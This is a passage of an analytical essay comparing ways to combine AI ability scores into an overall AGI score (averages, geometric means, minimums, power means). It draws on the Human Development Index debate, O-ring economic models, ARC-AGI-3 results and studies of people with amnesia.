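| Average | 50, 45 | 65, 60 | 26, 31.5 |
| Geometric mean | 40, 45 | 63, 58 | 25, 28 |
| Minimum | 20, 45 | 50, 45 | 20, 18 |

The ranking by average changes only with the harder mathematics test, because the average depends on the size of the gaps between systems, and that test shrinks the gap in mathematics from 35 points to 14. The ranking by geometric mean changes only with the easier memory test, because the geometric mean depends on ratios, and that test lowers the ratio of the even system's memory score to the uneven system's from 2.25 to 1.5. The ranking by minimum changes with either test.

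An average requires points to be of comparable size in every domain, and a geometric mean requires a score of zero to mean none of the ability. The minimum requires a given score, such as 45, to represent the same level in every domain. Separate pass marks for each domain don't require any of this, because if the memory test gets easier by 30 points, an evaluator can raise its pass mark by 30.

### Whether points are comparable across domains

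Reynolds calls this requirement commensurability and separates it from the question of whether one ability should compensate for another. Putting a legal test and a quantitative test on the same scale from 0 to 1 doesn't show that a gain of 0.05 is an equal improvement on both.

In the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents the level of a well-educated adult in every domain, but lower scores depend heavily on how many abilities each domain lists. GPT-5 scored 30% for speed because it got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic speed and nothing for the other seven parts, which include reaction time and moving a pointer. The score doesn't mean that it works at 30% of an adult's pace. It scored 40% for visual processing, with half the points for perception, two-thirds of those for generating images and video, and none for visual reasoning or scanning. Taking the minimum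 counts 30% in speed as worse than 40% in visual processing, but it's hard to say what the ten-point difference measures.

The problem is worse when the scores come from benchmarks of very different difficulty. Fourati also applies the coherence score to 17 benchmarks, two of which, AIME 2025 and MathArena Apex, are sets of mathematics contest problems. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on the first and 1% on the second. The average of the two is 47.5 and the geometric mean is under 10. The obvious explanation for the gap is that the Apex problems are much harder, but a strict rule would treat it as a severe imbalance between abilities.

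Scoring an AI system by the percentage of people it outperforms, as Google DeepMind's framework does, can change which domain looks weakest. Suppose adults' scores on two tests are normally distributed, averaging 88% in memory with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 40% in mathematics with a standard deviation of 15. A system gets 80% in memory and 55% in mathematics. By correct answers, mathematics is its weaker domain and its minimum score is 55. But it outperforms about 84% of people in mathematics and only about 2% in memory, so by percentile its weaker domain is memory and its minimum score is 2.

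On a percentile scale, zero means that everyone in the sample did better. A system that answers 70% of this memory test correctly would almost certainly be at the zero percentile, although it remembers most of what it's told. That score may be right for judging whether the system matches people, but it would be a poor reason to say that the system has no memory and to multiply its other scores by zero.

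Equal gains in test score can also produce very different gains in percentile. On the mathematics test, going from 40% to 55% gains 34 percentile points, but going from 70% to 85% gains only about 2. An average of percentiles therefore rises little when a system that already beats nearly everyone improves.

### How finely to divide abilities

Someone who objects to compensation between domains might also object to it within them. Fourati's weighted geometric mean lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%. GPT-5 scores 100% in three parts of that domain (deduction, planning and working out what others think), 50% in induction and 0% in adaptation. If the parts count equally, the geometric mean is about 5%.

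Adaptation, which causes most of that fall, is worth one point out of 100 in the AGI Score. The floor also affects these scores. If zeros were set to 1%, reasoning would score 48% with the weights and 35% without them.

An evaluator could use the weighted geometric mean inside each domain and still average the ten results. With Fourati's figures, GPT-5's total would then be 31 instead of 57. The evaluator could extend the same reasoning to the tasks within adaptation, and then to the questions within each task. An answer is usually either right or wrong, so a geometric mean of question scores, without a floor, would be zero after one mistake. Anyone who uses a strict rule therefore has to choose a level of detail below which strengths can offset weaknesses.

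The boundaries between domains matter too. Merging long-term memory storage and retrieval, as in CHC theory, gives GPT-5 a combined memory score of 20%, and its profile no longer contains a zero. An evaluator could also go the other way and split retrieval into fluency, where GPT-5 has 67%, and avoiding hallucinations, where it has 0%. The answers are the same in all three rows:

| Division of abilities | Average | Geometric mean (floor of 0.0001%) | Minimum |
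|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains, with storage and retrieval merged | 61 | 54 | 20 |
| Ten domains, as published | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Eleven domains, with retrieval split in two | 54 | 5 | 0 |

The claim that GPT-5 has an absolute gap therefore depends mostly on treating memory storage as a separate domain. That's reasonable, since learning something new differs from recalling what one already knows, but it affects the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean.

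Splitting a domain can never raise the minimum score, because the average of several parts is at least as high as the lowest part. Adding a new domain can't raise it either. The same system can therefore get a lower minimum score from a long, detailed list of abilities than from a short one.

Duplicating a domain has the opposite effect, changing the average but leaving the minimum at 0. If an evaluator counts mathematics twice, GPT-5's average rises from 57 to 61, and if storage is counted twice, it falls to 52. Exact duplicates are unlikely, but a list with separate domains for algebra, calculus and coding would similarly favor systems that are good at technical work by raising their averages.

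Factor analysis could in principle show which abilities belong together, but the CHC domains come from data about people. Reynolds cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models' scores on 12 tests. The scores correlated positively with one another and showed a strong general factor, but the four narrower factors beneath it had no clear interpretation.

The pattern may also change as developers build new kinds of model, so a division of abilities that suits one generation may not suit the next. In a preliminary analysis by Krakauer, which Reynolds also cites, a single component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks in 2023–2024, and for 64% after reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a second factor.

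### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has already faced many of these problems. Since 1990 it has published the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income. The index originally averaged the three, but in 2010 UNDP switched to a geometric mean.

Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) explain the reasons in *Measuring Wellbeing*. Klugman directed the UNDP office that produces the index, and Kovacevic was its head of statistics. Under the average, a gain in one dimension could make up for a low level in another at a constant rate, so the priority given to health didn't depend on how bad health was. They thought some compensation was realistic. For example, education or more money can help a disabled person communicate, but schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. They describe the geometric mean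 as a compromise between full compensation and none. They also liked that multiplying one component by a constant doesn't change the geometric mean's rankings.

The change made the lower end of each scale much more important. Klugman and Kovacevic acknowledge that if one indicator is at its minimum, the whole index is zero, whatever the other achievements are. They therefore interpret the minimums as subsistence levels, below which a society wouldn't be expected to survive. In 2010 the minimums were a life expectancy of 20 years, no schooling, and an income of $163 per person.

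Zimbabwe's income was only slightly above that. Ravallion notes in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* that its HDI was 0.14, the lowest in the world, compared with 0.24 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. To catch up through health alone, Zimbabwe would have needed to raise life expectancy from 47 years to 154. Through schooling alone, it would have needed to raise education per person from about 8 years to 41. Through income alone, it would have needed to reach only $240.

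Ravallion's figures imply that Zimbabwe's income was about $176, only 1% of the way up the income scale. If the scale's minimum had been $100 instead of $163, Zimbabwe's HDI would have been about 0.27, almost double its actual value, with no change in living conditions. The minimum is now $100, which UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) justify on the grounds that official income data miss subsistence and other nonmarket production.

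UNDP can defend its minimums with evidence about countries. In its notes, it calls them "natural zeros" and points out that no country in the 20th century had a life expectancy below 20 years. Nobody has comparable evidence about how little memory an AI system can have before its other abilities stop mattering. GPT-5 is also at the bottom of the memory scale, whereas even Zimbabwe was slightly above the bottom of the income scale.

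The data for a related UNDP measure, of inequality in schooling, do contain real zeros, because some people never went to school. UNDP adds one year to everyone's schooling before taking the geometric mean. For two people with 0 and 8 years, this gives an inequality of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a hundredth of a year instead would give 0.93.

The main objection to the new HDI was to its trade-off rates. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy. In Zimbabwe it was $0.51 per person, so a policy that raised incomes by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would have counted as progress in human development. In the richest countries it was about $9,000. The amount for the richest country was over 17,000 times the amount for the poorest, although their incomes differed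 by a factor of only 460.

This follows from the geometric mean's trade-off rate. Zimbabwe scored about 0.43 on health and 0.012 on income, so a small gain in income offset a loss in health about 36 times as large. The same arithmetic explains why the first percentage point of memory raises GPT-5's score so much. The index also uses the logarithm of income, which further increases the effect of an extra dollar on a poor country's score.

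In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office, replied that a country that has just had a health crisis, such as an HIV epidemic, should care more about health than before, and that an average can't reflect this. Any formula that does will automatically produce large differences in trade-off rates. Rodríguez also argued that the index measures people's capabilities, or their opportunities to lead lives they value, and doesn't put a price on life. An extra dollar expands those opportunities much more in a poor country than in a rich one.

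The reply also addressed the complaint that the new formula made Africa look worse. Rodríguez calculated that the region's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean makes little difference when scores are well above zero. Zimbabwe was an exception among countries, but people argue about AGI formulas mainly because of jagged profiles with a score at or near zero.

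Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that the old formula's constant trade-off was dubious but found UNDP's defense of the new formula inconsistent. UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it couldn't dismiss questions about the new ones. This seems right, and it applies to AGI scores too. Anyone who rejects the average because of the weaknesses it lets a high mathematics score offset should also say which weaknesses a high memory score can offset under the replacement.

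Ravallion preferred an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. In its usual form, it raises each component to a power between 0 and 1 and averages the results. It ranks countries in the same order as a power mean with that exponent, so a low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average, but a single zero doesn't make the whole result zero. A power mean with an exponent of 0.5 gives GPT-5 a score of 49.

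Later work doesn't clearly favor either side. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* found that the rival formulas mostly agree on how to rank countries, and that the 2010 version arguably does better where they differ. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, while the HDI produces more sensible rankings. A formula can therefore do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other, which is a reason to check both the trade-offs and the rankings of an AGI score.

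The HDI, too, uses the geometric mean only at the top level. Its education score is an ordinary average of the schooling adults have had and the schooling children can expect. UNDP considers full compensation reasonable here because many developing countries have poorly educated adults but are working hard to get every child into school.

Benin, one of UNDP's examples, has schooling scores of 0.213 for adults and 0.578 for children, and an overall HDI of 0.515. If UNDP treated the two schooling scores as separate dimensions, each with the same weight as health or income, Benin's HDI would be about 0.454.

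## The argument that the weakest ability limits the whole

The main case for a strict rule is a claim about how abilities work together:

1. General intelligence is the capacity to handle a wide range of tasks.
2. Many tasks need several abilities at once.
3. A system that lacks an ability fails the tasks that need it, however strong its other abilities are.
4. A score for general intelligence should therefore follow the weakest ability.

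The argument that a missing ability should bring the whole score down to zero depends on assuming that nearly every task needs that ability and that nothing else can take its place. Someone who can't read music, for example, will fail at sight-reading but can still do their taxes.

### The engine analogy

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to a high-performance engine and overall intelligence to its horsepower. They write that several critical parts of today's AI engine are highly defective, which severely limits its horsepower however good the other parts are. Without memory storage, for example, a model has to relearn the context in every interaction. Weak visual reasoning makes it harder for AI agents to work in complex digital environments.

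Taken literally, the engine analogy doesn't fit with averaging ability scores. An engine with nine excellent parts and no working fuel pump produces no horsepower, but averaging the scores of its parts would still give it a high rating.

Their results don't fit the literal version either, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and a zero in memory storage. A single failed part can stop an engine because an engine has one output, but a mind has many outputs, and memory storage is essential to some and makes no difference to others. A mathematics question, for example, usually comes with everything needed to answer it, so a model can solve it without remembering earlier sessions.

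Some domains depend on each other, so the average already reflects part of the damage a weak ability does to the others. GPT-4's zero in on-the-spot reasoning, for example, may partly explain why it scored only 4 out of 10 in mathematics. A strict formula would penalize the same weakness again.

Fourati makes the argument more directly, citing research on how the weakest component can limit an engineered system and how limited working memory or processing speed can hold back people's reasoning and learning. Fourati concludes that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", a minimal level of competence in every essential faculty. This is a threshold, so once a system has enough memory for its tasks, the argument gives no reason to keep penalizing it for being better at mathematics than at remembering, as the coherence score does. Requiring a pass mark in every domain would fit the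 argument better.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* reaches the more modest conclusion that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. This is a good reason to deny that the system is as general as a person, but it does little to justify a score of zero.

### Weak links in economics

Economists have worked out this kind of dependence in more detail, though for tasks in production instead of abilities in a mind. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, begins with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded because one type of component, the O-rings, malfunctioned at a low launch temperature. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Leaving aside equipment and constants, expected output is proportional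 to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If ten workers each have a q of 95%, the product keeps about 60% of its value on average. At 90% each, it keeps only 35%. A single worker with a q of zero makes it worthless. A restaurant also can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

The O-ring model multiplies workers' skills, which ranks teams of the same size in the same order as the geometric mean. It therefore doesn't support using the minimum. Replacing a 90% worker with a 99% one raises output by a tenth, even if someone else on the team is at 50%.

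Other models make the strictness adjustable. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study how automation affects economic growth. They combine the outputs of different tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, with a formula of this kind:

Y = (Y₁^p + Y₂^p + …)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task's output can replace another's. The formula is a power mean except that it doesn't divide the sum by the number of tasks. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) includes that division, so a worker's output in a two-task job is exactly the power mean of their skills at the two tasks.

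The ordinary average corresponds to an infinite σ, the geometric mean to σ = 1 and the harmonic mean to σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume σ = 0.3, which makes p about −2.3, well below the range of exponents in Fourati's coherence score. At that exponent, a system that scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth has a power mean of 26 and an ordinary average of 91.

Jones and Tonetti have some evidence that tasks in the economy are hard to substitute for one another. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US private business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. One would expect this if cheap computing can't replace the other things businesses need. They also estimate that 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had kept improving their machines but automated no new tasks. That figure is rougher,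 because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each period.

None of this measures how abilities combine in a mind, so there is no reason to expect the same exponent to apply. The weak link in their model is also rarely zero, because people do whatever machines can't. So an AI with a serious gap would speed up growth less than its average score suggests, but still be useful. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) conclude that measures that average the automation risk of a job's tasks overstate how much work AI will displace if the tasks depend on each other. Partial automation can even raise workers' income, because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable.

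However, an AI's weakest ability is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, since damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system even if it lacks other abilities. A regulator who relied on the minimum score could miss this danger.

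### How many abilities a task needs

A simple model can test how far a missing ability should lower the score. Suppose each task needs k of the ten abilities, chosen at random, and a system's score in each ability is the percentage chance that the ability is good enough for the task, independent of the others. If a task needs two abilities in which the system scores 90 and 40, the system has a 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% chance of solving it. The share of tasks it solves is the average of these products over all sets of k abilities.

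The system with nine perfect domains and a zero solves every task that doesn't need the missing ability. If a task needs k of the ten abilities, chosen at random, the missing one is among them with probability k/10, so the system solves 1 − k/10 of such tasks.

| Abilities per task | Nine perfect domains and a zero | 60 in every domain | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 57% |
| 2 | 80% | 36% | 31% |
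| 3 | 70% | 22% | 17% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 4% |
| 9 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

For the system with the zero, the average is exactly right if every task needs only one ability, and the minimum is right if every task needs all ten. The minimum and the coherence score both rank this system below the one with 60 everywhere, but it solves more tasks unless tasks need all ten abilities.

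Very little of GPT-5's fall from 57% to 17% comes from its uneven profile, so the fall supports the bottleneck argument less than it appears to. A system that scored 57 in every domain would solve 32% of two-ability tasks and 19% of three-ability tasks, because multiplying several moderate probabilities gives a low number whether or not one of them is especially low.

In the model, raising the weakest domain helps somewhat more than raising a stronger one by the same amount. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30 would add 3.5 percentage points to its share of three-ability tasks, while raising auditory processing from 60 to 90 would add 2.8. Under the coherence score, the first improvement would add about 31 points and the second about one.

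Strict rules do better if the scores represent levels instead of chances. Suppose each task has a single difficulty level, these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a system succeeds only if every ability the task needs reaches that level. The lowest required ability then decides the result. The system with 60 everywhere solves 60% of tasks however many abilities they need, so it ties with the uneven system at four abilities per task and beats it at five or more. GPT-5 would solve 38% of two-ability tasks and 28% of three-ability tasks. A system with 57 in every domain would solve 57% of both, so GPT-5's entire decline as tasks need more abilities comes from its uneven profile.

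GPT-5's published scores are probably closer to chances than to levels. Its 30 for speed, for example, combines full marks on some kinds of speed with zeros on others, so whether it can do a task that needs speed depends mostly on which kind the task needs. Tests with carefully graded difficulty would come closer to measuring levels.

### What real tasks demand

Real tasks don't draw on abilities at random. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, collected 19,535 questions from existing AI benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each question demanded of various cognitive capabilities. The scale runs from 0 (not needed) to 5, and level 1 is a demand that most adults would meet. They then merged capabilities that questions tended to need together, which left eight. The right-hand column here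 combines their figures for level 2 and above:

| Capability | Questions that need it at all | Questions that need it at level 2 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating and controlling information | 100% | 77% |
| Language | 100% | 85% |
| Semantic memory (facts and concepts) | 99% | 79% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 94% | 43% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 46% |
| Episodic memory (past events) | 50% | 28% |
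| Social cognition | 42% | 33% |
| Object permanence (keeping track of unseen objects) | 36% | 21% |

The average question requires about six of the eight capabilities at some level, which supports the bottleneck argument. But it requires only about four at level 2 or above, and fewer than one at level 3 or above. Lacking an ability entirely could therefore affect many tasks, while falling short only at the higher levels would affect few.

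It also matters which ability is missing. Lacking language would affect all of these questions, and lacking object permanence only 36%. If the questions drew on the eight capabilities at random, lacking any one of them would affect about 77%. The minimum treats a lack of language and a lack of object permanence as equally serious.

These figures describe mostly text-based benchmark questions, and Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has too little long-term planning and interactive tool use. They also surveyed 410 employees in six broad fields. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they picked five capabilities from a list of 18 and divided 100 points among those five. Planning, language, semantic memory, working memory and procedural memory (knowing how to do things) got the most points in nearly every activity. Other capabilities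 mattered more in particular fields, such as empathy in hospitality and sales.

This suggests that a gap in the common core would be a problem in almost every job, and a gap outside it mainly in certain jobs. But the survey can't show how many abilities a task needs, because respondents had to choose exactly five. It also asked how important each ability was, not how much of it the work requires. Respondents may overlook abilities they use without noticing, which could be why few chose object permanence.

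Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that the gains from AI also depend on whether the steps it can do are next to each other. Suppose AI can do five of the ten steps in a job. If they are consecutive, a person can hand over the work once and check the result at the end. If they alternate with steps that only a person can do, the work has to go back and forth several times. AI can do five steps in both cases, so counting them doesn't capture the difference. In the paper's data, workers are more likely to leave a step to AI when AI also does the neighboring steps.

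### Tools and delegation

A system that lacks an ability a task needs may still be able to complete the task with a workaround. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a program that monitors what is happening in the background, which in effect gives a model object permanence. Another ability can sometimes help. For example, careful planning can make up for a poor memory for things one intends to do, but excellent spatial reasoning won't let someone drive a car if they have never learned how.

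Hendrycks and colleagues try to keep workarounds out of their tests, whereas *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools. Its reasons are that developers often don't disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be hard to separate, and that the human brain has specialized modules too. The paper accepts the awkward consequence that better software around a model makes the model seem more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

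People also get around their weaknesses by delegating. In Kremer's model each worker does one task, so a chef who would be a bad waiter doesn't hurt the restaurant. Kremer describes how one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure, before Rembrandt added the face and hands. The most poorly done task limits a workshop like this, but a painter's weakest ability may never affect the painting.

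An AI system could delegate to people or to other AI systems in the same way, but it would have to notice that it needs help, explain the task and judge the result. A system can send a picture to a better image model, but it can't easily have someone else learn from its experience for it. Delegation therefore weakens the bottleneck argument more for self-contained jobs than for abilities that a system needs all the time.

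### Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, provides a fairly direct test of what happens when a system loses something it relies on. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both with only its own notes, which is the standard setup, and with its earlier reasoning preserved. Astra's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different settings for reasoning effort:

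| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, Astra scored 36 to 81 percentage points lower without its earlier reasoning, as the bottleneck argument would predict. Astra can work out the games, but that ability helps less if it keeps losing its earlier conclusions.

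OpenAI found a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in settings that suit its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same pattern.

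The Astra results also support the opposing view, that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. With notes only, going from low to maximum effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%, so more reasoning made up for much of the lost information. The result with no reasoning effort doesn't fit this pattern. Astra also invented a compact shorthand for its notes, with entries like "retract10 to2" for a planned move. Even at maximum effort, these forms of compensation left a gap of 36 points.

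The remedy also changed only the software around the model. Anyone who scores Astra by its weakest ability first has to decide whether that software is part of the system. ARC Prize reports both results, using the standard setup to compare models under the same conditions and the other to show how well a model works with its developer's own tools for managing context.

The restored information was a record of reasoning within a game, which is closer to working memory than to long-term memory storage. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well Astra would manage a project if it couldn't remember the previous week.

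### How to measure the bottleneck

Prunty and colleagues use a formula that can represent either side of the argument. For each ability that a task needs, they calculate a margin, m, which is positive if the system's level exceeds the task's demand and negative if it falls short. They combine the margins like this:

z = α − (1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τm))

A higher z means a better chance of success, and α sets the overall level. When τ is close to zero, z depends on the average margin, so one ability can compensate for another. When τ is very large, only the lowest margin matters. Suppose a task needs two abilities, with margins of +2 and −2, and α is zero. The system's chance of success is 50% if the margins are averaged, 21% at τ = 1, and 12% if only the lower margin counts.

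They chose τ = 1 using simulated systems whose true abilities they knew. For the ability hardest to estimate, the correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.76 at τ = 1, compared with 0.61 under averaging. The same formula had generated the simulated answers, so this doesn't show that real tasks follow that formula, a question they leave to future research.

Testing whether the weakest ability limits the whole would take results from systems with different ability profiles on real tasks whose demands researchers had rated. Suppose several systems fall equally short of the memory that a task needs. Those better at mathematics should succeed more often if mathematics can compensate, but no more often if memory is a strict bottleneck.

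The six Google and OpenAI models that Prunty and colleagues tested would be a poor sample for testing this argument, because their profiles all have much the same shape. The team rated each model's suitability for work with a power mean, and when they varied its exponent, an average of nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise rankings stayed the same. Researchers could create more varied profiles by turning off memory or tools in a single system, then see which tasks it fails. They could also record how often tools or people make up for a weak ability in ordinary use.

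The ratings of what tasks demand would also need checking. Prunty and colleagues note that human programmers rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, while AI systems often succeed at coding through statistical pattern matching. A machine may not need every ability that people need for a task, and only the machine's results on that task can show whether lacking an ability matters.

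## The argument from people with a missing ability

Illness and surgery have occasionally taken away most of one ability in a person and spared the rest. These cases are the basis of an objection to strict rules. The objection is that some people lack a whole domain and are still plainly intelligent, so that domain can't be necessary for general intelligence, and a rule that gives them a score of zero must be wrong.

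The minimum treats all ten domains as necessary, so one good counterexample is a problem for it. Literacy may be the easiest one to use. For most of history the great majority of adults couldn't read or write, and hardly anyone would conclude that they had no general intelligence. But each counterexample tests only one domain. It's hard to imagine people calling someone intelligent who couldn't reason at all, so the objection leaves room for a rule that requires reasoning and lets the other abilities offset one another.

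### People who can't form new memories

The best-known case concerns long-term memory storage, the domain in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., for severe epilepsy by removing part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. The operation made his seizures less incapacitating, but afterward he could form almost no lasting memories of events.

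Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, describe H.M. and nine other surgical patients. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined H.M. 19 months after the operation, he gave his age as 27, although he was 29. He had been talking to another doctor just before he came into the room, but denied that anyone had spoken to him. These are the scores of four of the patients after surgery, on scales where the average is about 100:

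| Patient | IQ | Memory quotient | Memory for recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 112 | 67 | Almost none |
| D.C., a doctor | 122 | 70 | Almost none |
| M.R. | 123 | 81 | Forgot many daily events |
| I.S., whose hippocampus Scoville spared | 122 | 125 | Normal |

H.M.'s IQ had been 104 just before the operation, and losing his memory didn't lower it. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives it as 116 at age 44 and 112 at age 71 or 72, more than four decades after the surgery. D.C. had been in one hospital for six weeks but said he had arrived the night before, and he couldn't learn the hospital's name however often Milner told him.

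If H.M. had earned full marks in the other nine domains, he would have had the same profile as the system with nine perfect domains and a zero. That system gets a lower minimum and a lower coherence score than a system with 60 in every domain. This ranking is hard to reconcile with Scoville and Milner's finding that H.M.'s general intelligence was good and his reasoning unimpaired.

The IQ scores are weaker evidence than they look, though. The Wechsler test that produced them measures what people already know and how well they solve problems on the spot. It doesn't measure whether they can learn something and recall it later, which is why Milner used a separate memory scale. An IQ of 112 therefore shows that H.M.'s other abilities survived, but it doesn't show whether memory storage belongs in a measure of general intelligence, because the test's designers had already left it out. The objection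 depends more on the everyday judgment that a man who could reason, do arithmetic and hold a conversation was intelligent.

### What the patients kept

H.M. could store new memories for his first 27 years, and he used that ability to learn to talk, read and calculate. A defender of strict rules can therefore argue that his case shows only that a mind can keep working after losing this ability, not that it could develop without it.

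Children with developmental amnesia, whose hippocampus was damaged early in life, are a better test of that. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem et al., 1997) describes three such patients, one injured at birth, one by age 4 and one at age 9. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events, but they attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were low average to average.

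A larger group shows the same pattern. In *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) report that 18 patients had a mean IQ of 95 and a mean memory quotient of 61, with normal working memory, literacy and numeracy. One patient, Jon, had to climb 171 steps out of an underground station on his way to their laboratory because the lift was broken. When he arrived, he had no memory of the climb and said he had taken the lift, explaining that he always took it.

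Jon's answer was wrong, but it shows that he had learned his usual route since his injury. People with developmental amnesia can't recall episodes but can learn facts, including current affairs, so their memory storage isn't at zero. Their hippocampal damage is also only partial. In the group of 18, the hippocampus was 28% to 62% smaller than normal. In *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020) dispute the idea that factual memory can do without the hippocampus, arguing that both factual and episodic memory need it.

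Even H.M.'s ability to form new memories wasn't quite zero. Duff and colleagues recount that he failed to learn the meaning of any of eight unfamiliar words, which healthy people learned in about seven attempts on average. At his rate of progress, he would have needed 335 attempts. But in a later test he knew a little about some people who had become famous after his operation. MIT News' *An unforgettable life* adds that he gradually got better at tracing a star while looking in a mirror, although he never remembered having practiced, and that he could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved to after the surgery.

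Probably nobody has ever grown up with no memory storage and become intelligent, since a child who retained nothing couldn't learn a language. People who lose the ability as adults have already used it to build their other abilities, and those who lose it in infancy keep enough of it to go on learning.

This limits what the cases prove about minds in general, but it matters less for AI. A language model acquires its knowledge and skills in training and keeps them afterward. GPT-5 was in roughly H.M.'s position, with a large stock of knowledge up to a certain date and no ability to add to it from conversations. Anyone who accepts that H.M. had general intelligence can't deny it to a model only because it scores zero in storage, though there may be other reasons to deny it.

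### The cost of the missing ability

The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who studied H.M. for decades, describes in *Who Was H.M.?* (2013) how other people had to remember for him what he had eaten, which medicines he needed and whether he was due for a shower. His family did this at first, and later the staff of the nursing home where he spent his last 28 years took over.

Other people with amnesia have had similar difficulties. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that young people with the condition can't become as independent as others their age, and rely heavily on relatives and teachers. One patient in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* was studying for a PhD when brain inflammation damaged his hippocampus. His verbal IQ was 116 at follow-up, but he had to give up the degree.

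All this supports the modest version of the bottleneck argument, in which a serious gap stops a system from doing some important things. An employer who wants an AI system to run a project for six months without supervision should worry about such a gap. But a person can need care without lacking general intelligence. Someone with complete paralysis may need more care than H.M. did, and nobody would lower their score for reasoning or knowledge because of that.

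### Missing senses and missing music

Deaf-blind people lack two of the ten domains, visual and auditory processing. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before the age of two. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote several books. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled lectures into her hand.

The framework from Hendrycks and colleagues would give someone like Keller a poor result under any strict rule. A deaf-blind person would score zero in the visual and auditory domains, and Fourati's breakdown of the domain scores shows that sounds and images also account for 60% of the working memory score. With full marks for everything else, that person would average 74, but the minimum would be 0 and the geometric mean would be about 6 with Fourati's replacement for zeros.

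Sight and hearing seem to be channels through which information reaches the mind, while general intelligence is what the mind does with it. That is a reason not to give either sense its own domain under a strict rule. The framework also leaves out touch, so Keller would get no credit for the sense she used instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* has a single faculty for perception, defined as getting and processing information from the environment. Under that division, a deaf-blind person has limited perception, and evaluators could detect that perception if they tested touch.

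People with congenital amusia have a narrower gap. They have lifelong trouble recognizing tunes or hearing that a note is wrong, despite normal hearing and intelligence. The AGI Score includes musical judgment and rhythm in auditory processing, so a person with amusia loses some points there but can still earn those for speech and voice, which keeps the domain score well above zero.

That protection disappears if an evaluator also applies a strict rule to the parts of each domain. Fourati finds that GPT-5's auditory score drops from 60% to nearly zero under a geometric mean of its parts, and a zero for musical judgment would lower a person's score in the same way. Few people would accept that a brilliant lawyer who can't follow a melody has almost no auditory ability, let alone almost no general intelligence. Amusia is therefore a stronger objection to strict rules for narrow abilities than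 to strict rules for the ten domains.

### A person and a milestone

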